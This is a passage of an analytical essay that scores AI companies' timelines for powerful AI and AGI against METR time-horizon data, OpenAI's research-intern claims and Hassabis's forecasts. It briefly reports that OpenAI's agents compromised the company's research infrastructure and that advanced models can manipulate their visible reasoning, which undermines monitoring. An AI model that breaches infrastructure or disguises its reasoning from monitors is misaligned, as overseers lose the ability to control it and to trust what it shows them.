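So everything has to happen in about 60 percent of the time the scenario allows. Its six months between a superhuman coder and powerful AI become about three and a half, so Greenblatt put the full automation of research engineering in December 2026. He used his judgement to fill in the earlier months, with progress speeding up as AI helps to build AI.

Each task length below is the time a skilled engineer at the company would need for the task without special knowledge of the project. A speed-up of 3 means AI is as useful as every research engineer working three times as fast.

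| Month | Timeline leading to powerful AI in March 2027 | Greenblatt's own expectation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Speed-up of 1.3; AIs complete half of 1.5-hour tasks | Slightly less on both counts |
| March 2026 | Speed-up of 1.8; AIs usually complete one-day tasks | About 2.7 hours |
| June 2026 | Speed-up of almost 3; AIs usually complete two-week tasks | About 4 hours |
| September 2026 | Speed-up of about 5; AIs usually complete tasks of many months | About 5.5 hours |
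| December 2026 | AIs do all or virtually all research engineering | About 8 hours; speed-up of 1.75 |

Greenblatt wrote that he expected December 2026 to look like March 2026 on the Anthropic timeline. The hours for March, June and September in the last column are interpolated, assuming steady exponential growth between his October and December figures. This is close to his own method, since he described his forecasts as mostly extrapolated trends.

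Under his milestones, AIs would by June 2026 usually succeed when asked to write production-ready software for running a large DeepSeek model on Amazon's Trainium chips. By September they would work at the level of a junior research engineer who needed some managing, but would still fail many tasks that only the best engineers can finish in a week. In October or November they would be able to rewrite the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch in another language, with similar performance. In February 2027 they would be able to do AI research as a whole.

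Going from one day of work in March to two weeks of work in June is a tenfold increase in three months, or a doubling about every four weeks. METR had never measured a growth rate close to that.

### Why 6 percent

Greenblatt mainly argued that such growth would be far above trend. Based on METR's trend, he expected AIs at the end of 2026 to complete 16-hour tasks half the time and 3-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, and he thought they would do worse on the messier tasks inside AI companies. That would fall far short of automating all of engineering, which in his timeline has to happen before powerful AI arrives.

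Progress could outpace the trend. AIs might greatly speed up AI research well before they could do all of it. Greenblatt agreed that this shortened timelines, but he expected large effects only from more capable AIs. He estimated that even engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70 percent faster. He also doubted that companies were about to get far more out of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind the reasoning models. A big algorithmic breakthrough could break the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large came about once a decade in the automation of software engineering.

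Each doubling might also get easier than the one before. A model that can notice and fix its own mistakes could in principle keep working on a task of any length, so its horizon might at some point rise sharply. Greenblatt objected that for the 2027 date to hold, this effect would have to appear almost in full within the next two doublings, somewhere between 2-hour and 8-hour tasks. He could make a curve of that shape fit the past data only by tuning it rather too closely.

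Greenblatt had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether. Eighteen months earlier, AIs could barely do software engineering on their own, and now they were decent at it. Someone who used them every day might reasonably feel that another eighteen months would make them fully capable of it. He conceded that the trend had been used to make predictions for only a short time, and that people may have picked it because it looked neat. He therefore put about 15 percent on AI making engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

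That is well above 6 percent because Greenblatt thought one to four years might pass between automating engineering and having powerful AI. Even if AIs could do all the engineering by December 2026, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not. Full automation of engineering is also a higher bar than the one METR uses, since METR compares models with good engineers, not with the best engineers at an AI company. AI often takes more than a year to get from beating decent professionals to beating all of them, and the last few skills needed for full automation may be the hardest to train.

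### The trend against the measurements

If a time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d), so d = t / log₂(h / h₀)

Greenblatt started from a time horizon of 1.5 hours on tasks inside an AI company in October 2025. He guessed that a model's horizon on those tasks is half its horizon on METR's tasks, which would then be 3 hours. Going from 3 hours to 16 takes 2.4 doublings, and he allowed 14 months for this, so the doubling time is about 5.8 months. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August gives a doubling time of 6 months.

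This was a forecast that progress would slow. Greenblatt had estimated a doubling time of about 135 days (4.4 months) for the first part of 2025. He later said he thought progress in 2025 had been unusually fast because companies were making the easiest gains in reinforcement learning.

Growth in AI models' time horizons didn't slow down. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6 reached about twelve less than three months later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the twelve-hour figure literally, since its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours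 in January, but by March she was guessing more than 100.

On 8 May 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Greenblatt had forecast 16 hours for December, and METR probably reached the limit of its measurements because models had got there about seven months early. He had cautioned in a footnote that METR's tasks might run out.

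METR therefore needed longer tasks. In their November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Starting from Greenblatt's 3 hours, different doubling times lead to these horizons by the end of December 2026:

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's long-run average | 12 hours |
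| 5.8 months | Greenblatt's November 2025 forecast | 16 hours |
| 4.4 months | The pace of 2025, as Greenblatt measured it in August | 27 hours |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 44 hours |

Extending the 2025 pace would have given almost exactly METR's 27 hours, a month late. The match is partly luck, because the 27 hours come from different tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's new tasks are far longer than the old ones and that some are more open-ended. A model that scores 27 hours on the new set might score differently on the old one, if the old set could still measure it. Cotra's guess of more than 100 hours was also about tasks like the old ones, so we can't say whether it was too high.

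Taken at face value, 27 hours is 0.75 doublings above the 16 hours Greenblatt expected. At his pace, models would have reached 27 hours in May 2027, so public models were about six months ahead of his forecast. The Anthropic timeline was much further off. Halving 27 hours to convert it to company tasks gives 13.5 hours, a level AIs pass in about April 2026 in that timeline. By September, they complete tasks that take many months. Even if "many" means only four, models in November were still more than five doublings short of that level.

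The conversion is a guess. Greenblatt later thought that horizons on company tasks were shorter than METR's by a factor of 2 or 3, which would lower the 13.5 hours to as little as 9. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in the human completion times that could change any horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That could erase Greenblatt's miss entirely, but it couldn't close a gap of five doublings.

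Measuring in doublings may even understate how quickly models improved. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so earlier models needed little improvement to achieve some of their doublings, while the models of 2026 had to become more capable for each one.

The models did badly at other tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To do AI research without human help, a system has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether a result means anything. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is poor evidence that a model can make such judgements.

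### Greenblatt's revision

By the spring of 2026, Greenblatt had nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised it from around 15 percent to a bit under 30. He had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be clearly faster.

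His largest error was about software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected horizons on these to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now put the factor at around 20 and thought it could be well over 100. An AI can write tests for such a task and keep changing its program until they pass. It makes many mistakes, but few are fatal because the tests expose them. Greenblatt had AIs work on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. With occasional reminders to keep going, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On a hard AI research problem, they made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* also describes AIs as doing best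 on huge but straightforward projects.

This matters for the milestones because Greenblatt had placed them in a single sequence. His timeline for Anthropic had AI rewriting the Rust compiler in October or November 2026, after it could handle months-long tasks of every kind. By March, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely on its own, and Greenblatt tentatively put AI's time horizon on tasks that are easy to check at between a month and several years. The C compiler doesn't quite meet his Rust test, which also required comparable performance. But AI was arguably ahead of his timeline in this one area and well behind it on ordinary engineering tasks, so looking only at compilers would have suggested that powerful AI was on schedule.

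He also partly conceded that doublings get easier. He thought this had already begun on tasks that are easy to check, somewhat earlier than his median estimate. He did not think it had begun for AI research in general, because he saw AIs' poor judgement as a major obstacle there and expected their judgement to improve more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. He guessed that AIs were at least several years from matching the best human experts' sense of which experiments to run.

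So his dates stayed far from Anthropic's. His median for what he called AI R&D parity was early 2031. That is the point at which an AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He put AI that beats top experts in every important field, a closer match to powerful AI, about three and a half years later.

In November, Greenblatt had said that if AI progressed faster than he expected but slower than Anthropic's timeline, he would shorten his own timelines and Anthropic should probably lengthen its own. Progress on time horizons did fall between the two forecasts. Greenblatt shortened his timelines, and Amodei's had already lengthened by February 2026.

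### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The most serious evidence against Greenblatt's scepticism came out on 5 November 2026 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over eleven weeks at the company, the evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

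The public basis for the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

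This doubling of pace isn't directly comparable to the fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to 3.6, because the seven months is an average going back to 2019, while Anthropic's baseline begins in March 2024, when progress was already faster. Greenblatt had put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months is only about 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as his figures for 2024 and 2025. The two reports then mostly agree, because METR's estimate of the speedup on the capabilities index also fell, to 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may have accelerated more than its rivals, but METR also raised the possibilities that the company's earlier scores were too low and that it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

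Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI.) Greenblatt's rule of thumb shows how surprising METR's figure is. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI is making progress about 70 percent faster. He thought companies would get that much from engineers working ten times as fast, a stage that even the Anthropic timeline hadn't reached by September 2026.

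It seems more likely that the rule was too pessimistic than that Anthropic's engineers really were that fast, perhaps because AI now helps with much more than engineering. The estimate could also be too high. METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3, which would put AI's contribution within the range Greenblatt expected. In a post listed by 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Greenblatt wrote that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had actually made its employees four times as productive.

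Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*. If that lead held, AI would meet Greenblatt's standard for powerful AI around the spring or early summer of 2027, close to his July deadline. But public models were about seven months behind the timeline that leads to March when measured by time horizon. The two comparisons conflict because the first measures how fast models are improving and the second measures what they can already do. A company can improve its models twice as fast and still have a long way to go, and the index doesn't show what score a system would need to do AI research unaided.

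### Models that outsiders can't test

The 27-hour figure is for public models, but Anthropic's forecast requires only that powerful AI exist, not that anyone release it. Greenblatt pointed this out in November 2025, and expected strong public evidence soon after such AI existed, either because a company would release it or because credible information would get out some other way.

Including internal models already changes the estimates. Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models make it untenable to claim that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, though he writes that one could argue this from the public models alone.

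The Anthropic timeline can be on course only if an unreleased model is many months ahead of public ones. The June 2026 milestone, two weeks of company work, is 80 hours, or about 160 hours on METR's scale using Greenblatt's conversion. If horizons double every 3.6 months, public models are about nine months away from that. They are about twenty months away from the September milestone, four months of work. An internal lead of nine months is conceivable, but twenty would be extraordinary. This calculation could overstate the lead needed if companies train models specially on their own code, as Greenblatt thought they might, because those models would do better on company tasks than the conversion implies.

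METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to an outside check, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but readers can't judge that material themselves. Lorica points out that the evaluators also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

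Even people who saw the private data disagreed about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic didn't announce until November that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. If insiders and evaluators can differ by months over a threshold the company wrote itself, they could easily differ over whether AI has "virtually fully" automated AI research.

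If a company automated AI research in June 2027 and told nobody, outsiders would see little sign of it on 1 July. That possibility doesn't make automation by June likely. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd, a writer who tracks AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it only by the end of that year. But since the evidence may surface late, it would be sensible to wait a few months past Greenblatt's deadline before scoring the forecast as a failure, and to give more weight to the findings of evaluators with inside access than to the abilities of the best model on sale.

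## OpenAI: from AGI to dates for an automated researcher

Amodei has kept one definition of powerful AI since 2024, while his confidence in the date has varied. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has changed the milestone he forecasts. In January 2025 he said AGI would probably arrive before January 2029. By October he was giving dates for an automated AI researcher instead, and in August 2026 he returned to AGI, saying he expected it by the end of the year. His critics think he changes the meaning of "AGI" when it suits him. But one of the October dates has passed, so we can check part of OpenAI's forecast without first defining AGI.

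### Altman's statements in 2025

At the start of 2025, Altman wrote in a blog post that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Time took this to mean AGI as defined in OpenAI's charter, and gave the example of an AI that could manage a complex coding project from start to finish. Altman gave no date for AGI, but he thought AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The Verge's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'* highlighted his statement that OpenAI's next aim was "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

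In an interview with Bloomberg that same week, Altman said AGI would probably "get developed during this president's term", though he also called the word AGI "sloppy".

Two weeks later, after some AI fans read teasers from OpenAI employees as hints that the company had already achieved AGI, Altman replied that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. He asked his followers to cut their expectations "100x". Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's staff, including Altman, had been promoting the new reasoning models. He wasn't withdrawing his forecast, since AGI could be more than a month away and still arrive by 2029.

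In June he told a conference held by the data company Snowflake that what counts as AGI mostly doesn't matter. He argued that people define it differently and make their definitions stricter whenever a model meets them. A week later he published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, and he gave years for narrower abilities: agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, systems that can work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked him for setting out his thinking, but accused him of trying to persuade people that everything would be fine when, in Mowshowitz's view, by default it wouldn't be.

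GPT-5 came out in August and disappointed many people. Within days Altman said in a television interview that AGI was "not a super useful term", because companies and people define it differently. But in September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there weren't "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Fortune (2025) called this his boldest prediction yet. The prediction is so vague that it would be hard to prove wrong. It is also hard to say whether it was bolder than the one in January, because 2030 is later than January 2029 but the system he described sounds more capable than AGI.

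Then in December he told Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology podcast, that AGI had gone "whooshing by". He said it hadn't changed the world much yet, and that people should now agree on a definition of superintelligence. The definition he suggested was a system that could do a better job as president of the United States or head of a major company than any person, even one helped by AI.

### Did he drop the term because of GPT-5?

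Altman was downplaying AGI well before GPT-5, so the timing doesn't support the suspicion that he lost interest when the model showed AGI was further off than he had said. In December 2024, Heath reported, Altman guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and "matter much less". Heath added that it wasn't the first time Altman had downplayed it. Altman then called the term sloppy seven months before GPT-5 and dismissed the question of its definition two months before. His remark in August was therefore nothing new, but journalists had a new reason to quote it because he made it the week after a disappointing release. He also didn't push his dates back by much, if at all, in the months after GPT-5.

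A better criticism is that he had been lowering the bar for AGI all along. Heath contrasted the December 2024 remark with OpenAI's statement nearly two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". Altman now expected that "AGI can get built, the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", and that many of the safety concerns would arise later, during a long transition from AGI to superintelligence. In December 2025 he said that something like this had happened. But OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it's hard to see how that could happen without employers noticing. Altman must have had something weaker in mind.

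The charge that Altman quietly redefined AGI has some merit, though "quietly" seems the wrong word. He repeatedly complained about the term in public and said he would rather talk about something else. But he didn't say which of his earlier statements about AGI still held under the new meaning.

Max Tegmark's explanation, which he gave to Goldman that August, is that vagueness keeps regulators away. A government might well want to restrict a company that says it will soon build a machine able to replace most workers, and worry less about one that talks about steadily improving products. This motive is plausible, and it would apply whether or not GPT-5 had gone well, but it fits OpenAI's conduct in 2026 less well. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed. In September, OpenAI wrote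 that the law should require it and its competitors to track publicly how far AI was improving itself. These are strange things to publish if the aim is to avoid attention, though they don't refute Tegmark, because a company can ask for rules in general and still lobby against particular bills.

Altman's reason for shifting from AGI to an automated researcher is that people use "AGI" to mean too many things. Asked in October 2025 when AGI would happen, he said that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process over a number of years. He preferred to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. This is a good reason, because the published definitions of AGI disagree badly, but it is weakened by OpenAI's failure to define the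 researcher precisely when it announced the date.

### The Microsoft clause

Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, also had a contract that gave it an exclusive licence to the company's technology, but its rights would shrink if OpenAI's board declared AGI. The Verge explained in January 2025 that this made Altman's claim to know how to build AGI commercially important. The reported profit threshold of $100 billion made an early declaration much less likely.

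The two companies revised the agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. It would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore still stood to gain from reaching AGI early.

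That arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI didn't use the term AGI in the announcement, and The Decoder reported that the "controversial AGI clause is gone". Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so in that respect the new terms matched what it was already doing.

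The contract may have influenced Altman's language, but we have no direct evidence that lawyers or negotiators shaped what he said. In August 2025 Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause, and Altman would have made those talks harder if he had kept announcing that AGI was near. But he was also playing AGI down in December 2024. The contract matters more for what came afterwards, because since April 2026 OpenAI has been able to call a model AGI without affecting what it owes Microsoft.

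### An intern, then a researcher

On the day of the October 2025 revision, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, held a livestream about the company's plans. Pachocki said OpenAI aimed to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder described the intern as a system meant to significantly accelerate human research, and the researcher as one capable of running independent projects. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the researcher to be an AI that could handle entire projects and not just answer questions.

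Many headlines presented these goals as predictions. In the livestream, Altman called both dates "plausible", as Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reported, and described them as the "core thrust of our research program". On X he wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal" but was publishing it because the potential effects were so large. Calling a date "plausible" commits a company to little more than saying it "could" meet that date, so neither a miss nor a hit should weigh heavily in judging OpenAI's foresight.

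Altman also wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI. He expected OpenAI's systems to make small new discoveries in 2026 and perhaps big ones in 2028. Judging by the company's mathematics results in 2026, that forecast was too cautious. He was enthusiastic about a safety method that depends on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, though he admitted it was "somewhat fragile".

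### Did the intern arrive on time?

OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an AI research intern. In August 2026, Pachocki identified the intern as Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). On 6 September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Constantin (2026) reported in *'We now have an AI research intern'* that Altman repeated the claim to developers at the end of the month.

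OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. This is easier to satisfy than the description from October 2025. A model can do well-defined tasks without speeding up research much, because researchers may spend most of their time on other work. OpenAI published measurements for the tasks but relied on "the broader impression many of us have internally" for the acceleration of research, and it cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its figures.

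The most quoted of those figures is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as three days of research output for each day that people work, but OpenAI was counting running time. With a workday of eight hours,

3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours

so the figure is equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each member of staff. Some of that time would have gone into failed attempts or work nobody needed. The growth is still striking, because before June the agents' total running time had been less than the researchers' own.

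Usage was also uneven. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began keeping track in January 2025, but the company noted that it also had far more computing power. One team had stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, because agents now did much of the troubleshooting.

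Success rates are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, counting only cases with a clear outcome. The rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. An intern also needs some supervision, and OpenAI's definition allows for this by including the words "under human direction".

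In November the company gave a less flattering figure, with its agents finishing 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported. This was the rate without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79 percent of the time but failed 75 percent of the complex coding tasks involving inference, the software that runs a model once it is trained.

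If agents finish slightly under half of these tasks alone, their 50 percent time horizon on OpenAI's research work is about three hours at best. METR's tasks have checkable answers, which must explain part of the gap between this and METR's 27 hours. OpenAI's researchers may also be faster than METR's newcomers, so the same task would count as shorter at OpenAI. Even so, three hours is well below the eight hours that Greenblatt expected for tasks inside AI companies by December 2026. His forecast, which looked too low on METR's tasks, may turn out too high on the messy work he was most concerned with.

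OpenAI seems to have met its September 2026 goal, if we use the definition it gave that month and accept its own measurements. An agent that needs steering can still be useful on a task of several days. The definition from the year before said the intern would significantly accelerate research. OpenAI has shown heavy use and rising success but hasn't measured the acceleration. It also didn't say whether the system was running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

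### Does March 2028 still stand?

The date hasn't moved since October 2025, so its slippage is zero. The wording has moved.

| When | What OpenAI hoped to have by March 2028 | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Altman on X | "a true automated AI researcher" | A goal it "may totally fail" to reach |
| October 2025, Altman in the livestream | "a legitimate AI researcher" | "Plausible" |
| June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | AI doing "a significant fraction of our research", in tandem with staff | "May" |
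| September 2026, OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | "Strong progress" towards it |

The June version is much weaker than the others. With three agent workdays for every human workday, someone could argue that AI was already doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by August 2026. OpenAI returned to the stronger phrase in September, but the same post described the researcher as one that "can work under human supervision". The year before, Pachocki had described a fully autonomous system. Supervision may only mean that people can stop the system, which is compatible with it working autonomously. But if people will still choose the questions and judge the results, OpenAI has changed what it is forecasting.

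The stronger version still looks hard to reach. Suppose the agents' horizon on OpenAI's tasks was three hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found on its own tasks. In the sixteen months to March 2028 it would double about 4.4 times:

3 × 2^4.4 ≈ 65 hours

That is about eight working days. An independent research project usually takes months, and somebody has to decide that it is worth doing. The calculation leaves out how reliable the agents would be and that progress could speed up as they take over more of the research.

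OpenAI said that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up. It also reported that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. That is weaker evidence that people direct the research, because a decision about what to study next might take a paragraph, while the code for the experiment takes thousands of lines.

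Pachocki's own doubts are mostly about safety. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published alongside the September figures, he wrote that "the core challenge of automating AI research is not 'getting there'" but, as Kahn reports his argument, getting there in a way that keeps people involved. He also wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing", because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning and sometimes complete long tasks without writing any. Altman had called this method fragile eleven months earlier. Pachocki now expected progress to depend increasingly on how well companies can monitor their models, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. But he also thought the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to build defences against other AI.

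If OpenAI acted on those hopes, the obvious step would be to give up the 2028 date. It had already slowed down once. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted Astra further, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training it analysed fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra lost, so most of the chips stayed in use. The restrictions delayed Astra, but OpenAI still kept to March 2028 when it reported them a month later.

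### Agents in the workforce

OpenAI's figures for 2026 also help to judge Altman's forecast that agents might join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. By June 2025 he was writing as if agents had arrived, which was true for programmers. Greenblatt estimated that AI was writing around half of Anthropic's merged code by October 2025.

It is less clear that the agents materially changed any company's output. OpenAI reported that its median researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026. OpenAI's researchers write a great deal of code and had early access to some of the best agents, so agents are unlikely to have changed much by then at an ordinary insurer or retailer. Amodei's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was also low, at perhaps 5 percent in the second half of 2025. Willison (2026), commenting on OpenAI's figures in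 *Research acceleration*, wrote that agentic engineering took off in 2026 at OpenAI and almost everywhere else.

The median may hide a few heavy users who were getting far more done in 2025. Still, the forecast seems right about agents arriving but six months to a year early about their effect. Altman had written only that these things "may" happen, so he wasn't strictly wrong, though companies that planned their hiring around the forecast would have acted too early.

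### AGI by the end of 2026

Altman kept returning to AGI after saying that it had whooshed by. Early in 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and said that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* reported that he also suggested more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028, though nobody knows how to measure that. That spring Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had settled the debate about how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI".

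In the June plan, Altman and Pachocki listed "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth among OpenAI's three main goals, which makes AGI sound like a product. By July, Altman was talking about what comes after superintelligence. He told an interviewer that he was considering that question for the first time in more than a decade (Fortune, 2026).

In August 2026, Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. He thought Astra would be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". In January 2025 he had forecast AGI by January 2029. If both forecasts are of the same event, the date moved about 25 months earlier in 19 months, a slippage of about −1.3. No other forecast discussed so far has moved earlier.

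The forecasts may well not be of the same event. In the TIME forecast, OpenAI decides what to call AGI, and outsiders need not be able to use the system. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the terms of October 2025, OpenAI would have had to convince a panel of experts that it had reached AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, which is harsh, but Brockman's answer left little room for another conclusion.

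The forecast is still open because its deadline is 31 December 2026. OpenAI could make it come true with an announcement, so it is better to judge the forecast by the charter's definition. An AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work should be good at the work OpenAI pays for. In November the company's agents were failing three quarters of its complex inference coding tasks, and OpenAI wrote that "humans are still central to AI development". OpenAI may have a stronger model that its researchers weren't yet using, but to meet the definition that model would have to be much better at this kind of work.

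## Google DeepMind: even odds of AGI by about 2030

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, has kept the same definition of AGI, unlike Altman, so we can compare his dates directly. In January 2025 he said AGI was three to five years away, and in March he said five to ten. The two ranges meet at 2030, and most of his later forecasts centre on that year. He moved clearly away from it only in October 2026, when he said AGI was two to three years away.

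### His dates since January 2025

The years in the right-hand column count from the month in which he spoke.

| When | What Hassabis said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 2028 to 2030 |
| March and April 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| May 2025 | "Just after" 2030 | 2030 or soon after |
| June 2025 | A 50 percent chance in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
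| July 2025 | A 50 percent chance by 2030 | Even odds by 2030 |
| January 2026 | "still on the same kind of timeline" | Even odds by 2030 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Some of these answers depended on the question. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, asked him whether AGI was a couple of years away, so Hassabis was giving a later date when he said three to five years. In May, an interviewer made him choose between before and after 2030. He gave the July figure on the Lex Fridman Podcast without being asked to make such a choice. It is the clearest of his 2025 forecasts because it includes both a year and a probability.

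At Davos in January 2026, the editor of The Economist asked Hassabis whether he stood by that forecast. He did, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, while Amodei, on the same stage, defended his own earlier date. The April statement comes from an article on a Chinese news site, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Hassabis gave his next forecast in May, in a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, though the article dates the forecast itself to June.

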